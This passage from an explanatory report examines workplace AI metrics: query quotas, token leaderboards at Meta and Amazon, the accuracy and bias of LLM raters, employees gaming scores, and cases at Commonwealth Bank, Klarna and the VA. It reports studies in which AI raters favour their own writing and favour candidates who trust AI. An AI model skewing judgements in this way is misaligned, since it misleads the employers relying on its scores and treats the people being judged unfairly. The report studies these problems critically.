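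### What disappeared when the quota fell

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found the quota of 200 queries time-consuming and hard to reach. Headquarters cut it to 100 in July, without looking at the usage figures or the queries. It announced the cut in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches thought the memo was a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the lower quota in July and another 8 by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old quota at the end of the year.

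This muddle gave Gong and colleagues something close to an experiment, because they could compare the change in a branch that switched to the lower quota with the change over the same months in branches that still required 200. Suppose queries per employee fall from 100 to 60 in a branch that switches and from 100 to 90 in one that doesn't. The lower quota then accounts for 30 of the 40-query fall, because the other 10 would have happened anyway.

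The lower quota reduced queries by 28.7 per employee per month, or 30 per cent. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. Other work-related queries fell by 2.7, which could be chance. Employees also made 11.5 more of the most relevant queries a month, meaning those about a specific task that named a product and included a particular customer, dataset or constraint.

These averages combine two very different groups. Some employees had landed between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota, and others never had. These are the estimated changes in monthly queries per employee, with the rows for the two groups worked out from the paper's estimates:

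| Employees | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Other work-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 |
| Had been near 200 | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| Had not been near 200 | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |

People who had been near the old quota made 20 fewer work-related queries a month, as well as 39 fewer worthless ones. Losing the work-related queries may be a real loss, but many of those 20 may have been filler on work topics. The classifier could not detect such filler because it sorted queries by topic, not by whether anyone used the answer.

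Gong and colleagues had individual output figures only for sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. These employees' monthly sales rose by 7 per cent after the cut, while AI use fell by 30 per cent over the same months. A manager who watched only the AI-use count might well have concluded that adoption was failing.

### How far to trust the sales figure

The switching dates were not random, because local HR teams decided when to tell employees about the lower quota. A well-run HR team might both pass on a memo promptly and work in a branch where sales were about to rise. Before the cut, branches that switched had averaged 88 queries per employee per month, compared with 67 in branches that never switched. The gap could be due to chance, but with only 42 branches, even a fairly large real difference could be hard to distinguish from chance.

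More reassuringly, sales and queries in the two sets of branches had been moving together until the switch. Gong and colleagues also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, and the real estimates for sales, total queries and worthless queries lay far outside what the shuffled dates produced. Leaving out any one of the eight sales branches made little difference. A method suited to a small number of branches put the sales effect between 1 and 14 per cent, so we can be fairly confident of its direction but not its size.

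In one check, Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own steady trend. The estimated fall in work-related queries was then 8.7 a month, more than a quarter of the total decline, instead of 2.7. The lower quota may therefore have discouraged some useful AI use.

It is also hard to see how the cut could have raised sales by as much as 7 per cent. Sales staff submitted about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which would save them less than half an hour at a minute each. In the paper's monthly records, each extra query of this kind was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales. At that rate, 28 fewer queries would correspond to a 0.7 per cent gain, a tenth of the estimate. The old quota may have done more damage than this if the month-end rush kept salespeople from closing deals. Gong and colleagues say their data can't separate the possible explanations.

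The study compares quotas of 200 and 100 at one company, so it doesn't show whether 50 would have been better still, or whether the company would have done better with no quota. First-time use rose briefly in branches that switched to 100, so the lower quota doesn't seem to have discouraged beginners. Without any quota, though, most staff might never have opened the assistant.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

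In the spring of 2026 the American technology industry had its own version of this, called *tokenmaxxing*, which meant using as many tokens as possible to look like a productive or enthusiastic user of AI. The evidence comes from company statements, a published memo and anonymous accounts that many employees gave to journalists, and there is no research paper that includes every query.

At Meta, an employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It counted the tokens that more than 85,000 employees used and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports a total of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average, which would have cost more than $1.4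 million at a list price of $5 per million.

Estimates of the total bill are rough. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts it at $900 million at list prices and perhaps $100 million or more after discounts. The price Munis used would give $300 million. These sums don't measure waste, because they include the tokens used for real work.

KiroRank, a leaderboard built by a group of Amazon employees, scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Staff could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the staff directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). Amazon told Lichtenberg (*‘We may be flying blind’*, 2026) that the leaderboard was a trial version that only some staff used. The company also kept statistics on AI use by team. All staff could see these at first, but later only the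 employees concerned and their managers could, the trade magazine Human Resources Director reports.

Almost all the evidence of what people did to climb these rankings comes from anonymous accounts. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon employees told the Financial Times their colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to automate unnecessary tasks. That account is second-hand, but some employees admitted to the news site 404 Media that they had cheated. One had started after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

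Engineers at other companies described much the same thing to Gergely. Developers at Meta were running agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. A Microsoft engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes to throw away. The engineer did this only to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". Salesforce expected engineers to spend at least $170 a month on two AI coding tools, and let them look up what colleagues spent. Many looked up the average and aimed slightly above it, much like the bunching that Gong and colleagues found at 200 queries.

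These accounts are believable, partly because they agree with each other and partly because a named Amazon executive confirmed that KiroRank had pushed up costs, but they don't show how common the behaviour was. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what had been published by November and described the reports of inflated use as anecdotal. The 31 per cent figure from MedTech Corp is a far better measurement, but it comes from a company that fined people and counted queries, so it can't be assumed to hold at Meta.

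### What the companies said about performance reviews

Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. By February the policy was in force and influenced promotions and bonuses, according to *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (Abdullahi, 2026). Although the stated expectation was impact, WIRED reports that in practice reviewers looked at how much people used AI, and heavier use was associated with labels such as "AI Native".

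Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, sent mixed signals about token use. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. "Keep doing it," Bosworth said. "No limit." But in an April memo quoted in The State of AI, he told staff that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it.

In September Meta told employees that their evaluations would no longer depend on how much they used AI, according to three people who received the message and spoke to WIRED. Meta also told engineers that token counts and AI adoption dashboards would play no part, Gizmodo reports. AI use had probably counted before, since Meta saw a need to announce the change.

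Amazon, by contrast, told the Financial Times that token statistics would not enter performance evaluations. Employees were sceptical, and one said, "Managers are looking at it." After KiroRank closed, a spokesperson said that Amazon did not require teams to use AI tools or track their use, although it did measure tokens to understand costs. But Amazon also wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, a target it could not check unless someone tracked use.

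### Why the leaderboards closed

Claudeonomics went offline in April, two days after The Information reported on it. A notice in its place said someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee who built it had chosen to take it down. Neither explanation mentions waste, but a company embarrassed by the coverage might have left that out.

Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, telling employees in an internal announcement that the leaderboard had done its job of making them aware of AI tools. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged to staff that the leaderboard had been built with "good intentions" but had created extra costs, and asked them not to use AI just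 for the sake of using it.

### Amazon's guideline of October 2026

Amazon continued to count AI use. On 27 October it published a memo to its software engineers alongside a revised description of their role. In the memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use, AI adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters". Terkowitz warns that turning them into targets could increase costs and make software more complicated, but also says that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and should continue to do so for some time.

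Amazon tells managers to find out why the lightest users of AI don't use it more, and to check whether the heaviest users are delivering correspondingly more, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In its memo, Amazon calls it "a finding, not a failing" if AI doesn't help with an engineer's work, and asks the engineer to write down why. Shopify had already renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard". Its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, so someone who left an agent running all night for no reason would have to explain it.

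The memo can consistently call a metric flawed and still recommend it, because a poor target may be a good way to decide whom to talk to. That works only if employees don't treat the metric as a target. The memo also says it is "appropriate" for engineers to use these metrics, with care, when they think about their careers, and that people who are not adopting AI or raising their output figures "are falling behind". Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) points out that the memo doesn't say whether the metrics enter formal reviews or promotions. An ambitious engineer could reasonably read all this as advice to use more tokens.

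Research can test the claim about correlation, though so far it has done so only at other companies. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software development tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10 per cent more commits (saved changes to the code). The researchers also sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, token use in a week near the top of the range was 39 to 240 times that in a week near the bottom.

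So a manager who sees a high token count learns very little about how much code someone wrote that week. The tokens may still have been useful for other work. When technical staff at JetBrains assessed the AI agents they used, nearly nine in ten of their assessments mentioned work other than coding, such as research or planning. Commits are also a crude measure because they don't reflect quality.

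Amazon could still be right about part of its claim, that the teams which took up AI most eagerly deliver more. A figure can distinguish strong teams from weak ones even if it is nearly useless for comparing one engineer's weeks. In the JetBrains data, the available measures of work explained 38 per cent of the variation in token use between engineers but only 13 per cent of the variation from week to week. Even a strong correlation across teams would not show that pushing a slow team to use more tokens would speed it up.

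### Did anyone make a worse decision?

The most serious allegation comes from a lawsuit over Meta's layoffs, which claims that token dashboards helped to select people for layoffs who had been on leave. The layoffs covered about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). If Meta used token counts in this way, it was partly measuring who had been away, and it probably lost some good employees as a result. Meta denies the allegation, and no court has yet ruled on it.

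Other personnel decisions are even harder to judge. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Whether that was a mistake depends on how good those engineers were and who replaced them. The Amazon employee whose manager complained about too little AI use faked more of it, which left the manager with worse information. There is no sign that this changed anyone's pay or job.

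Treadwell's message is good evidence that KiroRank cost Amazon money, but Amazon has not published a figure. Enthusiastic employees created the leaderboard, so the waste did not come from a manager making a bad decision based on a metric. Salesforce's minimum spend is closer to that kind of decision, and an anonymous engineer says it led colleagues to waste tokens on projects they would never ship. It is unknown how much this cost or how much useful experimentation the minimum encouraged.

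The best-documented bad decision is MedTech Corp's choice to require 200 queries when 100 would have served it better. Even this doesn't quite fit the argument, because the company chose 200 before it had any figures that could mislead it, and it changed the requirement when employees complained. Fifteen branches kept demanding 200 queries until December because of an unclear memo.

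## How accurate are the scores that AI gives to people's work, and how are they gamed?

An AI-generated score judges someone's work, unlike a token count. Suppose a company uses software to score its support agents' phone calls. The software records and transcribes each call, and a language model then infers such things as whether the agent was polite and whether she solved the problem. The system turns these inferences into a number, perhaps 72 out of 100, and her manager sees an average at the end of the month. Each step can introduce errors, and later steps seldom correct them.

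### Work that leaves no record

Amazon's warehouses show how much can go wrong at the first step. Software there calculates each worker's "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour, largely from barcode scans. Counting and timing scans involves less inference than scoring a phone call, but gaps in the scan records would also affect an AI system that used them. Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied these warehouses in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* by following workers' online forums between 2020 and 2022 and interviewing 16 workers, each from a different site.

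Picking and packing produce scans, but restocking a workstation or training a new colleague does not. One worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand, because otherwise the computer showed "I'm doing nothing". Another said that her figures got worse when a conveyor broke down. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Indian gig workers, who said they were penalised for things they could not control, such as traffic.

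Managers at Amazon could correct the records. When the system registered more than a few minutes without a scan, the worker had to explain the gap, and the manager decided whether to accept the explanation. Some workers said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. One said managers also hid hours in the system to make their own figures look better. These accounts show that a human check can add errors as well as remove them, but they come from a few workers and the fieldwork is several years old, so we can't tell from them how common such corrections are.

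A more capable model won't make up for a missing record. It might detect that a worker's scans stopped for 20 minutes, but without the conveyor's maintenance log, it can't distinguish a breakdown from a long break.

### How closely AI raters agree with experts

Researchers test the second step by giving the same work to an AI model and to human experts. Some recent results are good. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared six sources of ratings for communication skills in clinical conversations, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model came third for correlation with the consensus and had the smallest average error. Its agreement with the consensus was 0.746, where 1 is perfect. The researchers had picked GPT-5.4 from several models partly because it agreed well with the human ratings, so the result may slightly overstate its accuracy.

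Skills that matter in an office are harder to rate, even for people. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts rated how well people handled conflict and managed projects in conversations. Even after several rounds of joint practice, the experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.45 and 0.64. The AI agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. An employer could truthfully say that such a system is as good as a human expert, but two human experts would still often give the same employee different marks.

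Accuracy in one task is also a poor guide to accuracy in another. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) found that two older OpenAI models came close to HR managers' ratings of fluency, politeness and similar qualities in interview transcripts, while some other models did less well. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed many studies and found that agreement varied greatly, sometimes within a single study. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed marking guide and sample essays, and when the essays came from standard research datasets rather than small classroom tasks. Few employers have anything like a standard dataset of their own staff's work, so they can't assume that a supplier's published accuracy will hold for them.

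An AI score can agree closely with experts and still be a weak guide for a manager deciding whom to promote. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.75 with an expert's ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with what employees contribute. If the score contains no information about contribution beyond what is in the ratings, its correlation with contribution is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. Promoting people by the score would then work less well than using the expert's ratings. The score could do better if the AI detects things the expert misses or processes more of the calls.

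### When models prefer a style

An AI rater can agree fairly well with people on average and still favour one way of writing. The clearest evidence comes from a hiring study, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), which used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Several AI models each wrote a new summary for the top of each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Both described the same candidate, so a preference could only be about the writing.

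They measured bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. After adjustments for length, tone and other features of the text, the bias of the larger models ranged from 67 to 82 per cent. The highest figure was for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 if the two were equally good by these measures. The adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, but three of the models also consistently chose their own summaries when human judges had preferred the human-written one.

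To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model selected four of ten résumés for interview. Five had summaries written by humans, and the other five were for the same people but had summaries written by the model itself. The résumés with AI-written summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

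The bias is probably smaller in a normal performance review. The models in the main experiment saw only two summaries of the same person, so they could compare only the writing. A reviewer who also has sales figures and customer complaints has better reasons to prefer one employee to another. But many employees write a self-assessment, and those who ask an AI model to polish it could gain an advantage unrelated to their work. They may not need to use the same model as their employer, since GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3 to its own.

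Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced the bias from 79 to 30 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models, but only from 82 to 61 per cent for GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote brought GPT-4o's bias down to 30 per cent. However, even two voters choosing at random would have halved the 82 per cent bias to 41, and they would have diluted GPT-4o's good judgements as much as its bad ones. An employer should therefore check that a panel of models is still good at recognising better work.

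Irrelevant factors other than style can also sway an AI rater. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), AI screeners favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI over those who were sceptical. The paper also simulated company boards and found that those whose members trusted AI scrutinised proposals less well and were more willing to delegate decisions to AI. If real companies selected managers this way, they would have fewer managers inclined to question a score. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites audits in which AI reviewers of academic papers favoured authors from elite institutions and, in economics, also favoured men and well-known researchers.

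### From a judgement to a number

Two raters can agree about which work is better but use the scale differently. For example, one might give an average report 80 and the other 60. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this with 12 models from four companies. Each model scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

On average, the most lenient model marked 30 points above the human scores and the harshest marked 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, because correlation doesn't measure how generous a rater is. On a separate set of English essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent. The extremes of 11 models will naturally be further apart than two people,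 but in a fairer comparison the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

If an employer uses one model to rank all its staff, a harsh model does little harm, because it lowers everyone's score. Harshness matters a great deal if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harsher models failed 56 per cent of all the essays when they should have passed according to their human scores. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct the model's average. This cut the wrongly failed essays to 10 per cent of the total, but another 16 per cent now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

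Scores can also shift when the AI company updates its model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays 133 points fewer on average than Sonnet 4.5. If a company switched from the older version to the newer one between two reviews, its staff's writing would seem to have got much worse even if it hadn't changed. A bonus for improvement would then depend partly on when Anthropic released new models. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to reliably detect four of the five shifts. Newer models may well be more accurate, but adopting one changes the employer's scale again.

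Most of the models gave an essay a similar score each time, so averaging several attempts mainly made a wrong score more stable and did little to correct it. Managers may trust a score more than they should because it is consistent.

### What reaches the manager

Many systems break a score into parts, such as clarity, tone and problem-solving. A good overall impression can raise every part, which psychologists call a *halo effect*, so a manager who sees three high marks may have less evidence than she thinks. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was worse in AI models than in trained human raters. When six cheaper models scored each quality in a separate request, the effect fell by about half.

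By this stage most of the context is gone. The support agent's average of 72 doesn't show that she took the difficult calls, or that a software update in March changed the scale. Korn Ferry suggests connecting an employer's systems so that an AI tool can find, for example, that an employee missed a sales goal because of a special project, but the tool can find this only if somebody recorded the project in one of those systems.

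A manager could recover some of the context by asking the agent about her score. How useful her answer is would depend on how much she knows about the score, and in some of the British call centres described earlier, agents knew very little.

### How people behave when they know AI is judging them

People also change how they behave when they know that AI will assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly involving job or college applications. People presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected AI rather than a human to assess them, because they assumed that AI values analysis over feeling. Few of them knew anything about the system.

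In one study, people said they approached tasks more analytically when a human would assess them, and more so when AI would. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of themselves was 5.42 when nobody mentioned an assessment, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for AI. If a job required a score of 6, 27 per cent of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. Some of them might have reached 6 without AI assessment, because people's answers vary from day to day.

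This behaviour differs from most gaming because people may be wrong about what the AI rewards. A nurse who plays down her empathy could lower her own score and give the hospital a less accurate picture of her. The effect was stronger among younger people. When some people change how they present themselves more than others do, the employer is partly selecting people based on their beliefs about what the AI rewards.

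Saying that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When people were asked to consider why an algorithm might be good at something they hadn't expected it to be good at, their answers returned to the level for a human assessor. An employer could try something similar by telling applicants what its system looks for, although this would also help anyone who wanted to fake it.

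These studies are mainly about how people describe themselves. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, looked at work itself. They paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption among the best 30 per cent. Half the workers learned that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the other half that ChatGPT would. In fact, both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption. These were the average results:

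| | Human judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time per caption in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers with an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted text twice as often. Almog and colleagues conclude that, after adjusting for length, these workers' captions were worse, and both kinds of grader agreed. But the workers chose how long to make their captions, and longer captions often contain more detail. Without the adjustment, the graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. So it is unclear whether an employer would have been worse off overall.

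An employer might accept some loss of quality to save money. The graduate students' grading cost $6,480, while ChatGPT's cost $11.67 plus a day of programming. The workers were also partly wrong about what their judges would reward. Those who expected a human judge wrote shorter captions, but the graduate students rewarded extra length twice as much as ChatGPT did.

People can also write text to sway an AI rater rather than to inform anyone. An employer that scores documents with AI has to assume that some authors will try this, especially if their pay depends on the score.

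### When nobody knows what the score rewards

An employer can make gaming harder by keeping the scoring method secret. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a freelancing platform that did this. Its algorithm gave each freelancer a score that affected their access to clients, but freelancers could not tell what raised or lowered it. Over more than three years, Rahman interviewed freelancers, collected documents and observed the platform as a registered user.

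The freelancers still tried to influence the score. Some experimented to see what would raise it, while others did less on the platform to protect the score they had. Their choice depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had recently dropped. Secrecy may have prevented precise gaming, but it also kept good freelancers from learning from the score how to improve, and gave some a reason to avoid work they could have done well.

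Clearer rules might help, but the evidence is thin. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 Indian gig workers and found that supportive HR practices had the weakest link with performance where algorithmic control was moderate. The paper suggests this is because rules are hardest to understand at that level. But the survey measured how tightly the algorithm controlled workers, not how clearly the rules were explained, so it doesn't test this directly.

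### Looking busy in warehouses and on the road

The Amazon workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed knew fairly well how their rate worked, and they had found many ways to raise it. One printed copies of the barcodes for items and shelves, then scanned them while standing in one place. A worker with ten copies of a book to shelve would scan the same copy ten times and then put all ten away at once. If the system sent workers on a route with items far apart, some logged out for five minutes so it would give the route to someone else.

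Some of this saves effort. Scanning ten books in a row may be quicker than following the official procedure ten times, and Amazon loses nothing as long as the worker counts correctly. But when a worker avoids a long route, a colleague has to walk it instead. This raises the first worker's rate and lowers the colleague's, but the warehouse ships no more than before. A manager who compared the two rates would misjudge both workers.

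Food couriers in China game the map that shows customers where they are. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 couriers and 23 customers of delivery platforms there. Many customers take a stationary dot on the map as a sign of laziness, although the restaurant may be slow or the courier's phone may have lost its signal. Couriers can lose money if customers complain, so they try to look as if they are always moving.

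One courier knew faster shortcuts but often followed the platform's route, because the shortcuts went through places without a signal and he would "disappear from the map". Others delivered an order early because its status looked likely to provoke a complaint, even when another order was closer. Customers judge the couriers in these cases, without an AI-generated score, but the tracking system still distorts the work by giving couriers a reason to deliver food more slowly in order to look faster. There were too few interviews to show how much time this wastes.

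### The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district had a similar problem with a statistical score long before language models. It used a *value-added* model, which compares pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier tests and attributes the difference to the teacher. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its methods secret. The district used the scores in decisions about teachers' jobs, and in 2014 the teachers' union and several teachers sued.

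In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, federal judge Stephen Smith ruled in May 2017 that the claim about fair procedure could go to trial. He found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district did not check SAS's calculations either. It had told teachers that correcting one score would mean reanalysing the whole district, which would cost money and could change everyone else's score.

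The judge did not find that the scores were inaccurate, and he dismissed the claim that it was irrational to use them. Scores that are right on average can still be wrong about a particular teacher because of a clerical mistake, such as a list of her pupils that includes some she never taught. Without the data and the method, she can't find the mistake. The two sides settled in October 2017, when the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

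The ruling rested on the US constitution's protection of public employees, so it gives most private-sector workers no similar right. But the practical problem is the same in a company that buys AI scores from a supplier. A language model can write an explanation for each score, which SAS's system could not, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached the score that way. The employee still needs to see the recording or document that the model judged.

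### Different remedies for error, bias and gaming

Suppose an AI system scores two analysts' reports out of 100, and both analysts deserve 70. Each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The second analyst has a chatbot polish her reports, and the system scores that style 5 points higher.

On a single report, she will score higher than her colleague about 67 per cent of the time. If the manager averages 16 reports each, the random errors largely cancel out but the 5 points remain, so she comes out ahead about 96 per cent of the time. The extra data makes the manager almost certain of a difference that doesn't exist. Averaging doesn't reliably remove mistakes in the records either, such as the broken conveyor. Someone who can see the record and has the authority to change it has to correct them.

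An employer can test for bias by changing one irrelevant feature of a document and scoring it again, as Xu and colleagues did with résumés. If a polished version of the same report gains 5 points, the scoring is biased towards polish, and the employer can try to remove the bias or adjust for it. The employer needs to repeat the test after every model update. Having people score a sample of the work also helps, provided they don't share the same bias.

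Gaming is harder to correct for because people respond to the correction. If the company deducts 5 points from reports that look polished by AI, analysts will learn to make theirs look less polished, so a rule that worked on last year's reports may fail on this year's. The company would do better to reduce the rewards for a few extra points, or to check the scores against something analysts can't easily influence, such as whether their forecasts came true.

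These remedies can conflict. Employees need information to find errors, but the more precisely they know what earns points, the easier the score is to game. One compromise is to show each employee the work and records behind her own score, let her correct them, and give the full scoring method to an independent auditor. The support agent could then point out that the system had scored somebody else's call as hers, without being told which phrases raise her score.

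## Have AI-related figures already led managers to wrong decisions?

At least one large employer has come close to admitting that an AI-related figure led it to a wrong decision. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had justified by citing a fall in calls after it introduced an AI voice bot. That figure was an estimate of what AI had saved the bank, not a score of anyone's work. Cases of a manager misled by an employee's AI score are harder to find, probably because employers seldom publish such scores and the employees rarely learn how they were used.

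### Fewer calls at an Australian bank

Commonwealth Bank's voice bot went live in June 2025. It identified what each caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank declared 45 customer service jobs redundant. The bank reported 2,000 fewer calls a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

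Staff gave their union a different account. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* says calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank withdrew the cuts about a month after the announcement.

The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. According to the union, managers also admitted that they had not properly allowed for calls to keep rising for several months.

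The bot may still have saved staff 2,000 calls a week. For example, if staff used to take 50,000 calls a week, demand grew by 5,000 and the bot handled 2,000, staff would have 53,000 to answer. The bank would then need more people than before, despite the saving. If that is what happened, the figure was correct but left out the growth in demand.

The saving also looks too small to justify the cut. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each, or nine a day. On a 38-hour week, each call would have to take 51 minutes to fill their time. This calculation isn't conclusive, because not all of the 45 spent their days on the phone and the bot may have shortened other calls. But either the bank was counting on other savings too, or it used the figure more to justify the cut than to decide on it. The union took the second view and accused the bank of "trying to dress up job cuts as innovation".

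The bank's chairman, Paul O'Malley, told shareholders at the 2025 annual meeting, "We made a mistake." He was answering Kathryn Sullivan, who had helped train the bank's chatbot before she lost her job. Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* that Sullivan said some of the jobs the bank offered back differed from the old ones. The mistake affected about 2 per cent of the roughly 2,400 people in the bank's contact centres and lasted weeks.

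### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch and did the work of 700 people, TechSpot reports. The company paused hiring for more than a year while it concentrated on AI. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality".

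Klarna's cost figures seem to have been right. Its customer support became cheaper and its revenue per employee rose, according to ITPro, although revenue per employee tends to rise at any company that stops replacing people who leave. But the figures didn't measure how well the chatbot served customers, and a chatbot can take part in most conversations without solving most problems. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pulse, tested it and found that it recited the documentation and soon handed him over to a person.

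Klarna did not describe Siemiatkowski's remarks as a U-turn, though many news reports did. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes a spokesperson saying "we're very much still AI-first". The company was still not replacing employees who left, and it had taken on two freelance agents. It hoped a larger group of freelancers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Later that month Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, presents the change as an adjustment.

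Siemiatkowski's admission, much like Albaugh's about Boeing, supports premise 2, that managers go wrong by trusting figures that omit important costs. It is weaker evidence that Klarna ended up worse off. He put no number on the lost quality, so outsiders can't weigh it against the savings. Klarna also hired only two people, and it would presumably have hired more if it thought the whole policy was a mistake.

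### Contracts for veterans' care

The clearest example of a wrong figure comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then under Elon Musk. By his second day he had written an AI tool to find VA contracts to cancel.

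The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the results. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It showed the AI model only the first 10,000 characters of each document and asked it to find the total value. The model sometimes picked an irrelevant number, and some of the documents were out of date. ProPublica points out in its analysis of the instructions that the correct values were already in a public database.

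It is much less clear that the wrong values led to wrong decisions. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation, mostly because they did not directly support patient care or because VA staff could supposedly do the work. A contract could get that label whatever its value. The labels were unreliable too. The model marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients for cancellation, even though it had found no details of the contract.

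ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research. The VA says its experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before cancelling any. Lavingia says VA staff corrected the wrong values. He also said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

If those reviews were thorough, the tool did little more than flag contracts to check. But VA employees told ProPublica that in earlier rounds of cuts they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Democratic senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Their staff had examined more than 650 cancelled contracts and thought that most served veterans directly or supported critical operations, Capitol Releases reports. The senators opposed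 the cuts, and the VA had not given them a full list of cancelled contracts, so their analysis can't show how good the reviews were.

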